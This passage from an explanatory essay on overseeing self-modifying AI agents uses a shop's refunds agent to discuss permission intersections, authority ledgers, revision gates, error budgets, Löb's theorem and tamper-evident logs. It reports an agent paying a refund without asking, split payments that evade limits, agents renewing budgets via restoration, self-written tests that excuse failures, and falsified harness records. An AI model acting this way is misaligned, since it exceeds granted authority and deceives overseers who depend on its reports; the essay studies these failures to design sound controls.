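Checking revisions is not enough if an agent can act outside its written rules, as the refunds agent did when it paid $140 without asking. The parent also needs a check at the moment of action. In a nested system, an action should go ahead only if every level allows it:

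A(effective) = A(managers) ∩ A(coordinating agent) ∩ A(refunds agent),

where ∩ means the actions that the sets have in common. Adding a level can only shrink this set. If the managers allow unapproved refunds up to $100 and the coordinating agent allows up to $80, the refunds agent can pay at most $80, even if its own rules say $500. When it passes work to a subagent, it can pass on $80 or less.

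How a system combines its levels matters. Progent lets an organisation write a fixed policy that takes priority over the policy for the current task. Shi and colleagues say that the combination can never allow more than the fixed policy does on its own. But in the algorithm they print, the task policy decides any call that the fixed policy neither explicitly allows nor forbids. Suppose the managers' fixed policy covers refunds but does not mention store credit. On its own, that policy would block store credit by default, but if the task policy allows store credit, the agent can issue it.

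Explicit prohibitions still hold under this algorithm. But the combined policy allows everything the fixed policy allows and possibly more, the opposite of the stated guarantee. A task policy also cannot block a call that the fixed policy explicitly allows. Requiring both policies to allow a call would solve both problems.

A check of this kind covers only the actions that pass through it. AWS describes a gateway for AI agents that blocks every tool call by default and allows only those that Cedar policies permit. If the refunds agent could also log in to the payment provider's website with a browser, payments it made there would bypass the gateway. Similarly, when Progent runs as a separate program between an agent and its external tools, it can't control tools built into the agent.

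A check on revisions is useful even if the check on payments works. The payment check reduces the shop's losses, but without a check on revisions, the refunds agent might promise a customer $105 before the payment system refused. Checking revisions also shows the managers what the agent is trying to change. The check on payments is still more important, because it works even when a rule has drifted without anyone proposing a revision.

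In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain why such a check should be simpler than the agent it guards. Engineers normally justify confidence in a critical system by understanding how it works, because testing alone can't show that failures are extremely rare. The shop would need about three million refunds in a row without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in a million, and any change to the agent would restart the count. Bloomfield and Rushby think engineers can't currently understand AI components well enough to justify such confidence, so they propose trusting those components less and surrounding them with guards that engineers can understand and verify.

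Some guards may need AI, and simpler guards should then check them, with conventional software as the last layer. For the shop, that layer could be a program that reads an amount, looks up an order and compares two numbers. Judging whether a photo shows a torn jacket is much harder without AI. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the same difficulty for self-driving cars, whose guards may need AI to detect other vehicles. The shop could have a second model judge the photos and rely on the payment program to limit the cost of the model's mistakes.

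### Limits that span several actions or agents

A guard that checks one payment at a time misses split refunds, like those for the three jackets. If a customer returns goods worth $180 from one order, the refunds agent can pay $90 twice. A solver that compared the rules for single payments would also find no conflict, and its proof would be correct, but for a different limit from the one the managers intended.

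The guard needs to know what the shop has already refunded on the order. The limit then becomes

amount already refunded on this order + this payment ≤ $100,

unless a person has approved the refund. When the agent tries to make the second payment, the sum is $180 and the guard refuses. Cedar can express this rule because a request can carry extra information about its circumstances. The figure should come from the payment system, since an agent that supplied its own total could get it wrong.

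Simultaneous requests can also get past the limit. If two copies of the refunds agent each ask to pay $90 at the same moment, the guard might read a total of zero for both and approve both. It has to check the total and record the new payment in one indivisible step, so that the total it checks for the second request includes the first payment.

The daily limit raises a similar problem. Suppose the coordinating agent replaces the refunds agent with two agents, one for clothing and one for gift cards, and gives each the original limit of $2,000 a day. Neither agent has wider permissions than its predecessor, but together they can spend $4,000 a day. Ten such agents could spend $20,000. Spending uses up a budget, whereas several agents can hold the same permission to read a file without using it up.

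The shop can divide the budget, for example into $1,200 for clothing and $800 for gift cards, but one agent may then run out while the other has money left. The shop can instead keep a single running total that both agents must check before each payment. This uses the money more flexibly but stops all refunds if the total becomes unavailable.

Other permissions can be harmless until they are combined. If one agent can read customers' bank details and another can send messages outside the company, the two could leak the details together, although neither could alone. Progent can apply one policy to a whole group of agents, and Shi and colleagues tested this with a coordinator and six specialists. A single policy makes it easier to see every tool call in one place, but its rules still check one call at a time.

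### Conserving authority when agents change

Agents that revise themselves make budgets harder to track, because the parent has to decide what each new version inherits. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, propose a ledger that sits outside the agents and treats each version as a separate holder of authority. For each budget, the ledger maintains the condition

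amount already spent + amounts that all active versions may still spend ≤ original grant.

It also sets a separate ceiling on what all active versions may hold at one time.

Suppose the managers grant the refunds agent $2,000 for the day, and it has spent $500 when the coordinating agent splits it in two. The new agents can share at most the remaining $1,500, say $900 for clothing and $600 for gift cards. The ledger retires the old agent and activates the new ones in a single step, so the old and new agents can never spend the same money.

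Later, after the clothing agent has spent $700 of its $900, the managers restore an earlier version of its rules. The restored version gets at most the remaining $200. Even if its files are identical to the old ones, the ledger records it as a new version and does not reset the allowance. Without this rule, an agent could renew its budget by breaking and being restored.

The ledger also records each version's ancestry. If the managers withdraw a version's authority, every version descended from it loses its authority too, including one that was offline at the time and tries to make a payment later. A descendant can continue only with a new grant of authority from an independent source. No version can approve itself, and its proposer must not control whoever approves it.

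Zhu and Wang wrote 32 test cases, of which 14 were legitimate changes and 18 were violations. They compared their ledger with simplified versions of four other approaches:

| Approach | Correct decisions out of 32 |
| --- | --- |
| Keep the agent's authority for as long as its session lasts | 14 |
| Refuse to carry authority over after any change to the agent | 18 |
| Withdraw authority along chains of delegation | 23 |
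| Check each new version separately against its parent's ceiling | 29 |
| Shared ledger | 32 |

The fourth approach is closest to an ordinary containment check. It misses only three cases, but one of them is copying a budget to several new agents, which could be among the most expensive mistakes for a shop.

The ledger scored perfectly on tests for which Zhu and Wang chose the cases, decided the correct answers and built the simplified versions of the other approaches. The tests therefore show that the software does what its design requires, but they do not measure how often such violations occur or how well rival products would handle them.

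The researchers also checked the software with a separately written program, which accepted all 64 records from running the cases through two interfaces and rejected 28 records that they had altered. They then stopped the software at 16 points while one version was replacing another, and each time it restarted with exactly one active version.

Tests with real self-modifying agents were narrower. Zhu and Wang used one descendant from OurArk, a public system whose agents produce new versions of themselves, and one copy of an agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that evolves coding agents. In both tests, the ledger activated the new version and rejected a request from the old one. The researchers chose the Darwin Gödel Machine edit themselves instead of running that system's evolutionary process.

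The guarantees depend on every protected action passing through the ledger, and on the ledger having an accurate record of who controls whom. The prototype doesn't verify who sends a request, so a real shop would have to add that check. It also lets only one active agent hold each kind of permission, so a shop with two refunds agents would have to define separate refund permissions for clothing and gift cards. The design doesn't cover merging two agents into one, and it can't reverse payments that an agent has already made.

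### What no checker can decide

Zhu and Wang do not try to determine whether a modified program behaves like the original, which no method could do for every program. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has such a property.

No checker can predict for every program whether it will break the managers' limit on refunds. For any calculation that makes no payments, someone could write a program that runs the calculation and then pays a $500 refund without approval. This program breaks the limit only if the calculation finishes, so a checker that could predict violations for every program could also tell whether any given calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

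The theorem matters when the refunds agent revises its rules by writing code, such as a new tool for assessing claims. It does not apply to a language like Cedar, whose policies are too restricted to contain arbitrary calculations. Even when the theorem applies, it may still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe. The managers could require the agent to write its rules in a restricted language, or refuse any code that their checker can't prove safe. They could also let the code run but check each payment it tries to make.

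A solver can't compare rules written in plain language. "Pay promptly when the evidence of damage is reasonable", for example, does not define a set of permitted refunds, so someone has to translate it into a formal policy first. AWS offers a tool that translates plain English into Cedar policies and checks them with automated reasoning. These checks can find faults in a policy, but they can't establish that it expresses what the writer meant.

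Even simple rules can change when they are translated into code. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that should allow refunds of "$500 or less", but the code shown there requires the amount to be less than 500, so it would refuse exactly $500. This mistake makes the rule slightly stricter, but a similar one could make a rule looser. Before approving a translation, the managers could look at a few cases close to each boundary, such as $499, $500 and $501, and say which ones they meant to allow.

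A rule that looks precise can also depend on a vague term. A policy might allow a refund if "damaged" is true, and the solver would take that value as given. But if the refunds agent decides what counts as damage, it could start to include a loose thread or a creased box. The formula would stay the same, and the proof that it is within the managers' limits would still hold. Somebody would have to look at the claims the agent accepts to notice the change.

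## Testing a proposed revision before it takes effect

A revision can stay within the managers' limits and still work badly. The shop has to try it on cases to learn how well it works, and should do so before the revision affects customers.

### The gate, step by step

Suppose the refunds agent wrongly refused 20 damage claims last month because the customers had thrown the broken goods away and couldn't send a photo. It proposes to accept the courier's damage report instead. A gate could handle the proposal in eight steps:

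| Step | In the refunds case |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Trigger | A monthly count shows 20 wrongly refused damage claims |
| 2. Proposal | The agent submits the new wording, the failure it should fix and the claims it should not affect |
| 3. Replay of past cases | The gate runs the current and proposed rules on 500 old claims with known outcomes |
| 4. Unseen tests | The gate runs both on 300 claims that the agent has never had access to |
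| 5. Comparison | The gate compares the results with those of the current rules and of the baseline, the version that the managers approved in January |
| 6. Decision | A manager refuses the revision or admits it to a trial, since it would lead to more refunds |
| 7. Limited trial | The new rule applies to one damage claim in 20 for two weeks, with a cap of $100 a day on refunds under it |
| 8. Promotion | The new rule applies to all damage claims from the start of the next session |

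In the replay, the new rule pays 18 of the 20 claims that the agent had wrongly refused. It also pays 12 false claims, because couriers file a damage report even when only the box is dented. The gate sends the proposal back with those 12 claims attached, and the agent narrows the rule to reports of damaged contents. Replaying only the 20 failures would not have revealed the problem, so the replay must also include claims that the old rule handled correctly.

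A test must run the current and proposed versions on the same cases. *SafeEvolve* (2026) describes a system that changes one component of an agent's harness at a time and runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, so that it can attribute any difference to the edit. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) warns that a single update may contain several lasting changes, and that treating them as one unit makes it harder to see which ones matter for safety. If the refunds agent also edits the program that reads courier reports, the gate should list and test that edit separately.

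The test includes unseen claims because the agent studied the old ones before writing its proposal. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) notes that revisions chosen for their measured score can fit the tested cases too closely or lose earlier abilities. Each detailed result also gives the agent information about the unseen claims, which makes them less useful for later tests. The gate should therefore report only whether the revision passed, and the managers should replace the claims from time to time.

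Comparing the proposed rules with the current rules shows what this revision changes, and comparing them with the January baseline shows the changes that have built up over many revisions.

For the decision, the managers need to know how much harm to working cases they can tolerate. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, derive a sufficient condition. Let Z be the share of cases that the current agent fails, L the gain from those cases as a share of all cases, and δ the largest average change that the gate permits on cases that now succeed. The revision improves the agent overall if

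L > (1 − Z) × δ.

Suppose the agent handles 900 of 1,000 claims correctly and the gate permits a 2% change on those. In the worst case, a revision would spoil 18 of them, so it must fix at least 19 of the 100 failures to be approved. If the agent already handles 990 correctly, the permitted loss is almost 20 claims but only ten failures remain, so the gate could never approve a revision, even one that fixed all ten. Measurement errors lower the accuracy at which this happens. Cai and colleagues' remedy is to measure the losses each revision causes instead of assuming the largest permitted loss.

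The condition applies to averages, so a revision that paid one large false claim could still pass if it also corrected enough small mistakes. The managers should therefore keep a short list of cases, such as the three $80 jackets, that every revision must decide correctly.

A limited trial can reveal things that old claims cannot, such as whether customers behave differently under the new rule. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) recommends such a staged release ("canary deployment") alongside tests on held-out cases. With the $100 cap, a two-week trial could cost the shop at most $1,400.

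### A gate that rejected a third of successful repairs

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues built a gate for agents that write their own instructions (*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, 2026). A program outside the agent scores its work after every turn. If the scores stall or drop and the program also finds a specific failure, such as a wrong tool call, it stores the case as evidence. The agent then writes a rule to prevent the failure, but has no access to the scorer, the gate, the stored cases or the record of promotions.

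The gate replays up to three past failures of the same kind and up to two "protected" cases, which are sessions in which the agent did well on some measure. All scores run from 0 to 1. The gate promotes the rule if at least one failure improves by 0.05 or more and no measure drops by 0.05 or more in any replayed case. When it can't replay sessions, it checks whether the failure becomes rarer in the next three sessions, but doesn't test any protected cases.

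The researchers ran the system with four models on office, command-line and customer-service tasks. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate promoted 1,244. Of the 383 rules it rejected after a replay, 211 had fixed their original failure but damaged a protected case. Another 420 rules passed the replay. So about a third of the rules that fixed their original failure (211 of 631) did measurable harm elsewhere, and a gate that tested only that failure would have accepted them.

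The true share is probably higher, because two protected cases are a small sample. If a rule breaks one working case in ten, two cases chosen at random will both miss the damage 81% of the time. The gate would need 29 randomly chosen cases to have a 95% chance of finding it. The researchers count 824 of the 1,244 promoted rules as having passed only a forward trial. In the command-line runs, where the gate had to rely on forward trials, it rejected no rules.

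Agents with the system scored higher than agents without it in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. Tayebati and colleagues did not test agents that kept every rule they wrote, so the gains may come entirely from the rules and not from the gate.

In one set of runs, the benefit disappeared as rules accumulated. GPT-5.6 Luna began the office tasks 0.017 ahead of the same model without the system and finished 0.016 behind, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. Each rule had passed the gate. A further check replayed stored cases under all the rules together, but it tested for a drop of 0.05 in a single case, and the decline was smaller and spread over many tasks. The rules may have contradicted each other, or there may have been too many for the model to use well.

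The system also cost 1.72 times as much to run and took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long. A rule under trial is already in force, so it can affect real work before the gate accepts or rejects it. A refunds gate should therefore finish its replays before a revised rule takes effect.

### How much a clean test result is worth

Suppose the courier rule makes no mistakes on the 300 unseen claims. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The managers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, n tests without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate.

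A failure rate below 1% may still be too high. A rule that fails on 0.5% of claims would pass all 300 tests 22% of the time, and it would then make about 50 mistakes in every 10,000 claims.

The calculation also assumes that the claims are independent and resemble future claims. If 200 of the 300 came from one flooded delivery van, those 200 amount to little more than a single test. If all 300 concern clothing, they give no information about gift cards.

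Repeated proposals also make it more likely that a harmful revision will pass the gate. Suppose each harmful revision has a 5% chance of passing. If the refunds agent proposes 50 of them over a year, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and the average number that pass is 2.5.

### Dividing an error budget

The managers can instead set a limit for the whole series, say a 5% chance of ever accepting a bad revision, and divide it equally among the tests. With 50 revisions, each test may have an error rate of at most 0.1%. The total risk can't exceed the sum of these error rates, even if the tests are not independent.

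If nobody knows how many revisions there will be, the shares have to shrink. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give one suitable schedule, in which test number k receives

αₖ = δ / [k(k + 1)],

where δ is the total budget. With δ = 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83%, the third 0.42% and the tenth 0.045%. However long the series lasts, the shares never add up to more than 5%.

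The gate reserves each test's share of the error budget before it reads any results, and a refused or interrupted test still uses up its share. Otherwise an agent could submit the same revision repeatedly until it passed by luck. Each test needs valid new evidence, and the candidate can't alter the evaluator, the test data or the budget record. Under these conditions, the chance of ever accepting a revision that brings no improvement is at most δ. The guarantee covers only the score that the designers chose, so it doesn't correct flaws in that score, such as a customer rating that ignores false claims.

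Wu and colleagues tested several gates in a simulation in which a program adjusted the settings of a numerical method. They ran 2,000 histories of 40 rounds each. A quick check on eight tasks let at least one worthless or harmful change through in 76.5% of the histories. The budgeted gate let none through but used 8.9 times as many evaluations, and the true rate could still be as high as about 0.19%. A gate that gave every revision an ordinary 5% test on new data also let none through and used fewer evaluations than the budgeted gate, so in this simulation the protection came from the new data and not from the budget.

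The budget did make a difference in a second set of simulations, where it cut the share of histories with a mistake from 3.35–3.95% to 0.15–0.20%. However, nearly all the mistakes it prevented were changes with no effect, and the gate also accepted fewer useful changes.

In a small experiment with an image classifier, the gate accepted a first revision that raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points. It rejected a second revision that had seemed 0.43 points better during development but did no better than its predecessor on the confirmation images. In a later version of the paper, the researchers stopped counting some of their earlier gains as certified because the published graphs did not support them.

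Wu and colleagues credit earlier work on budgets by Feng, Emerson and Simon, who in 2021 studied how medical prediction models can deteriorate through a series of approved changes, each judged not much worse than the last. They called this "bio-creep".

An accepted revision can also change which cases arrive next. A more generous refund rule may attract more false claims, so last month's claims would not reliably show how the rule will perform. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes a budgeted gate that corrects its tests for such shifts, but does not prove that the combined method is safe.

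### The price of a strict gate

Good revisions become less likely to pass as each revision's share of the budget shrinks. Wu and colleagues calculated that, with up to 512 observations per test, a modest but real improvement would pass 28.7% of the time at an error rate of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time at the tenth revision's lower rate.

More test cases can compensate. For one simple test, Wu and colleagues give a sufficient number of paired cases:

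n > (2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²,

where μ is the true improvement, α the permitted error rate and β the acceptable chance of missing the improvement. To detect a gain of five percentage points 80% of the time, the shop would need about 7,200 claims for a test at 5% and about 13,100 at the tenth revision's rate. More efficient tests need fewer, but a small shop may not have enough claims to prove that a modest improvement is real.

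Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that for many gates this trade-off eventually stops improvement altogether. The preprint considers gates that sort revisions by measurable features on which safe and unsafe revisions overlap. For such a gate,

share of safe revisions accepted ≤ C × (share of unsafe revisions accepted)ᵇ,

where C and b depend on the overlap and b is between 0 and 1. If the gate reduces its error rate quickly enough, for example in proportion to 1/n² for the nth revision, the expected number of good revisions it ever accepts is finite. In one of Scrivens's examples, a gate that may accept one unsafe revision in a million proposals could accept at most about 87 good ones.

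That figure depends heavily on how well the evidence separates good revisions from bad. The formula in the preprint gives 87 when the two groups differ by one standard deviation on the measured feature, and about 40,000 when they differ by three. Wu and colleagues prove a similar limit for gates whose evidence per test stays bounded, but note that the limit does not hold if a gate can collect more evidence. A team that spreads a fixed budget over many revisions should therefore expect the evidence needed per test to grow.

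The result also applies to continuous changes in a model's parameters, and Scrivens leaves discrete changes to future work. Edits to written rules are even further from the theorem's assumptions. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) summarises a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues that instead places the limit in the range of functions a self-modifying agent could learn.

Scrivens's alternative is a gate that accepts only changes it can prove safe. One version estimates how fast the model's behaviour can vary with its parameters and accepts a change if it is too small to use up the safety margin. On GPT-2, an early language model, this gate accepted 35.2% of safe changes and no unsafe ones, if its estimate of the rate of change was right. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), a companion paper, reports that all 18 sorting gates it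 tested failed. But the paper's proofs cover only a specified domain, and its safety test for language models consisted of ten prompts.

### Proof as the strictest gate

The Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, runs its current program while it searches for a proof that switching to a new one would be more useful than continuing both the current program and the search. It switches only if it finds such a proof. Wu and colleagues explain that the necessary model and proof are hard to obtain in practice for a complex learning system, so they settle for statistical evidence.

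*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a proof about the outside world has to assume how probable different events are, so it is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. Assuming that 1% of customers lie, the refunds agent might prove that the courier rule saves money. If 10% lie, the proof may still be valid, but it doesn't show that the rule saves money in practice.

Another difficulty arises when a system has to approve a successor that reasons as it does. Suppose the coordinating agent takes only actions that it can prove safe, and its proposed replacement does the same. The agent can't examine every future action in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that any action the replacement proves safe is in fact safe. Because both versions use the same proof system, that system would have to prove that its own proofs of safety are reliable.

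Löb's theorem, published in 1955, rules this out in all but trivial cases. Write □φ for "the system can prove statement φ". The theorem is

if □(□φ → φ), then □φ.

In other words, if the system can prove that its own proof of φ would be trustworthy, it can already prove φ. As *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer". In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff examined the consequences for a series of agents that each build the next, and the problem became known as the Löbian obstacle. A system can prove that a successor's proofs are trustworthy if the successor uses a weaker proof system, but then each generation can prove less than the one before.

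Logicians have offered several replies. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting the successor think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. Its other solution replaces provable truth with a notion of what a reasoner may assert. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) instead weakens the agent's beliefs, so that the agent has strong evidence for each belief but no general confidence in its own beliefs. Löb's theorem can't be derived in the resulting logic. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* considers reasoners whose estimates later arguments can overturn. It suggests that such reasoners could plausibly trust themselves, but does not prove it.

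The obstacle matters less for the shop than for a machine that rewrites all of itself. The shop's gate is a fixed program that proves particular statements, for example that the courier rule never allows an unapproved refund above $100. It doesn't have to prove that its own reasoning is sound. The obstacle would return if the refunds agent or the coordinating agent could replace the gate with one it designed.

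### Tests that repeat the author's mistake

Nobody can prove that the courier rule will work well for customers, so somebody has to write tests for it. Tests written by the refunds agent can repeat the rule's mistakes, even though that agent has the most information about the problem. If the agent counts a dented box as damaged goods, it will write a test in which the owner of a dented box should get a refund, and the faulty rule will pass.

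Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026) saw this happen with coding agents in *Vestrum*, a system that improves an existing harness using one to ten long tasks. They published a record of the checks it tried and dropped. When agents wrote and graded their own checks, the checks repeated the logic of the repair. Some used the code's own formula to calculate the expected answer, and in other cases the agent dismissed a failed check as a fault in the test. A separate reviewing model found real bugs, but fixing them did not change any of the benchmark's hidden test results.

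Other checks lowered scores. In the UltraHorizon benchmark, agents have to work out the hidden rules of a simulated world. A gate that required sufficiently varied evidence held back the agent's answer in every development run, and the score was 26.7 instead of 36.7. With a set of changes that tested rival rules against withheld observations, the score was 26.7, compared with 53.3 without them. An early gate that replayed past observations let the agent commit to an answer in only two of six runs, because the agent couldn't write a rule that the gate would accept.

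A later version of the replay gate, combined with better records of the evidence and a plan for gathering more, raised the validation score from 26.7 to 33.3. When the researchers switched the gate off in the final tests, the score fell from 70.8 to 64.1. There were few development runs, and these gates checked conclusions within a task rather than lasting changes to an agent's rules. But the agents had the same difficulty that a refunds agent would have. According to the record, verification could reject a conclusion but could not identify the right one.

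For example, three rules could fix last month's 20 refusals: accept courier reports, trust customers who have bought five times before, or give people another two weeks to find a photo. All three might pass the replay. To choose among them, the gate needs cases where they give different results, such as a first-time customer with a courier report and no photo. If the old claims include no such case, the shop has to collect some or ask a person which outcome the shop wants.

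Before testing proposals, Vestrum also filters out those that merely copy facts from the development tasks. In a biology benchmark, a reviewing model rejected five of 19 proposals for this reason. The refunds gate would need a similar filter to reject a rule that names the 20 customers whose claims failed.

### Code, models and people as reviewers

*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trading agent that ran for weeks using live market prices and simulated money. Every night the agent reviewed its day and proposed changes to its trading rules. It couldn't place orders during this review. Code and a person divided the work of testing the proposed changes.

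The code checks three things before a revision takes effect. The rules file must be identical to the one the agent started from, the version number must go up, and the agent must not have changed its own authority or switched a strategy's monitoring on or off. None of these tests whether the new rules would lead to better trading.

For the first two and a half weeks, each nightly revision needed the operator's approval. The operator approved four and refused two, after a median delay of 8.8 hours. Both refused proposals had passed the code checks. The agent proposed buying chip shares nearer their current price after a rise, but the operator expected the price to fall back. One of the approved revisions fixed a limit on the size of a holding that had never had any effect because it used percentages where the system expected decimals.

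For the next five weeks, nightly revisions took effect as soon as they passed the code checks, without the human review that had previously come first. All 56 passed, usually within two minutes. The operator could still change rules through a separate chat channel, and later used it to remove 11 of the 19 rules the agent had added, after a median of eight days.

The lack of refusals doesn't show that the 56 revisions were good, since the code never tested their quality. The 11 removed rules weren't necessarily bad, because an operator may reorganise a strategy for other reasons. The paper can't establish which arrangement was better, because Zhang was both the operator and the paper's first author, the market changed between the two periods, and the paper gives no investment returns.

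The operator also missed that four strategies sat in draft status for days with their stop-loss orders inactive, because every page displayed them as normal. Before launch, a separate review had found that approving an old proposal could silently undo a newer safety change. To avoid the same problem, the refunds gate should confirm when it approves a revision that the current rules are still the ones it used in its tests.

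| Reviewer | Can catch | Likely to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | An outdated file, a forbidden edit, a fall in a measured score | A well-formed rule based on poor judgement |
| Model | A rule copied from its test cases, a likely exception, an unclear term | A mistake that it shares with the rule's author |
| Person | A wrong assumption about customers or the market, an unwanted goal | Anything the screen hides; details in a long queue |

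A reviewing model needs testing too. While building their system, Tayebati and colleagues found that the scoring model was penalising agents for using the system's own harmless tools. This error appeared in 14% of the explanations they sampled, and in 0.17% after they clarified the model's instructions. Letting a reviewing model refuse a proposal is also safer than letting it rewrite one. When Parashar and colleagues had a model recheck finished answers on a memory benchmark, it rewrote 82 of 120, repaired five and spoiled nine.

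For the courier rule, code could run the replay and compare the scores. A model from a different developer could then look for missing exceptions, and a manager could read the ten claims where the old and new rules differ most.

### The cost of refusing good revisions

A gate that refuses every revision never accepts a bad one, but the shop keeps rejecting 20 valid damage claims a month. At $60 each, those customers lose $1,200 a month, and some will shop elsewhere. This loss is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in any record of failed revisions.

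*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) acknowledges that its own system's restrictions can reject useful but more far-reaching changes. It recommends treating edits to guidance differently from edits to the evaluator that defines a correct result. The managers could do the same for refunds. They might test a new way of wording replies on 30 replayed conversations, but require 300 unseen claims and a capped trial for a change in what counts as damage.

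They can also measure how often the gate is wrong. Every few months, they could submit ten revisions they know are harmful and ten they know are useful, mixed in with the refunds agent's own. If the gate stops all the harmful ones but passes only two of the useful ones, it probably needs more test cases. Loosening its threshold would let through more useful revisions, but also more harmful ones.

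## Auditing revisions, detecting drift and rolling back

Some harmful revisions will get past even a strict gate, and others, like the refunds agent's note about early refunds, will never reach it. So the managers also need ways to find and undo bad rules already in force. Both tasks depend on records started before anything goes wrong.

### What a revision record must hold

Suppose a manager approves the courier rule in its narrower form, which accepts only reports of damaged contents. The record might read:

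| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Old text | Ask for a photo of damaged goods |
| New text | Ask for a photo of damaged goods, or accept a courier's report that the contents are damaged |
| Author | The refunds agent, version 14 |
| Reason | The agent wrongly refused 20 customers who had thrown the goods away |
| Evidence | Results on 500 old claims and 300 unseen ones; the 12 false claims that the first draft would have paid |
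| Approver | The manager's name, the time, and the exact text on the screen |
| Inheritors | The gift-card agent, which copied the rule on 9 March |

The record needs the complete texts, because a summary can leave out an exception that matters later. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) likewise requires the record of a decision to contain the full account of it. After the approval, the software has to keep adding each agent that copies the rule to the list of inheritors. Otherwise, nobody will know which agents to check if the rule turns out to be bad.

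An approval should apply to one exact text. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Yue Zhao and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhao from the author of *Nestology*) illustrates this with an invented case. A firm claims that a person approves every external email. Its agent logs a confirmation in its own chat window and then emails a document to a press address, but the server that issues permissions has no record of an approval for that recipient and file. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the claim. If the log for that hour is missing, nobody can tell whether anyone approved the email. The shop can avoid such disputes by storing a fingerprint of the approved text with each approval and refusing to load any rule whose fingerprint differs.

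An auditor also needs to know what the managers are claiming, and "We review all rule changes" is too vague to check. Yue Zhao and colleagues would have the managers name the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim, who writes those records, and how to decide from them whether the claim is true. For example, the managers might claim that one of them approved every March revision that led to larger refunds, and offer the approval log and the file store's log as proof. Even complete records would not show whether that manager understood the revisions.

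### A log that reveals tampering

The shop can link its records in a chain to make later edits visible. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a permission system for agents that gives each record a sequence number, the previous record's fingerprint and its own fingerprint. The software computes each new fingerprint from the previous one and the new record's contents.

A toy version shows how this works. Let each fingerprint be the remainder when

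10 × previous fingerprint + entry number + new limit in dollars

is divided by 97. The log below records three changes to the claim size at which the refunds agent must ask for a photo.

| Entry | No photo needed up to | Calculation | Fingerprint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $20 | 10 × 0 + 1 + 20 = 21 | 21 |
| 2 | $40 | 10 × 21 + 2 + 40 = 252 | 58 |
| 3 | $60 | 10 × 58 + 3 + 60 = 643 | 61 |

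Suppose an intruder later changes the $40 to $50. The fingerprint of entry 2 should now be 68, but the log still has 58. If the intruder corrects that, entry 3 should have 64 instead of 61. To hide the change, the intruder has to rewrite every later entry. Real systems use a function such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same fingerprint.

An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can still produce a consistent chain, so *aiAuthZ* lets operators store the latest fingerprint in a separate place that accepts additions but no changes. This also helps detect deletions at the end of the log. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a privacy filter for assistants that watch a user's screen, acknowledges that its chain check accepts a log whose latest entries are missing. If the shop sends the number of entries and the last fingerprint to an outside party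 every evening, that party can detect both rewriting and deletion. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that anyone relying on a log that only the operator controls still has to trust the operator.

Revision records may contain customers' details, which the shop might later have to erase. In *aiAuthZ*, the operator can make the private contents unreadable while keeping their fingerprints, so the chain still passes its check.

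None of this helps if an entry was false from the start. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the software around a coding agent keep a false record in 28 runs. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model never produced in the other 14. The chain passed its check every time. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

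Records can be incomplete without intent to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, left tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 ordinary runs. When the model sent several calls at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

Careful reading is an unreliable way to detect alterations. Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records and asked models and people whether anyone had altered them. One of the better models flagged 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. By majority verdict, people flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones.

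A second, separately written record worked much better. The researchers had the surrounding test environment log the messages between the agent's software and the model, then compared the two records. In a test with rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of 84 clean records. The alterations were all single changes made by the researchers, so the result may not hold for an agent that tries to falsify both records.

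The shop's existing file store and payment system could serve as second writers. The file store can log every change to a rules file, and the payment system can log every refund. If the file store logs a change with no matching revision record, someone has revised a rule without approval. If a revision record has no matching change in the log, the approved rule may never have taken effect.

Even a complete and accurate log doesn't show that a decision was sound. The chain would record the coordinating agent's approval of one refund per item with the right text, time and approver. It would also pass its check while the shop paid $240 for the three jackets.

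### Four proposals from *Nestology*

*Nestology* proposes several ways for a parent to watch its subsystems but reports no trials of them. Four bear directly on drifting rules.

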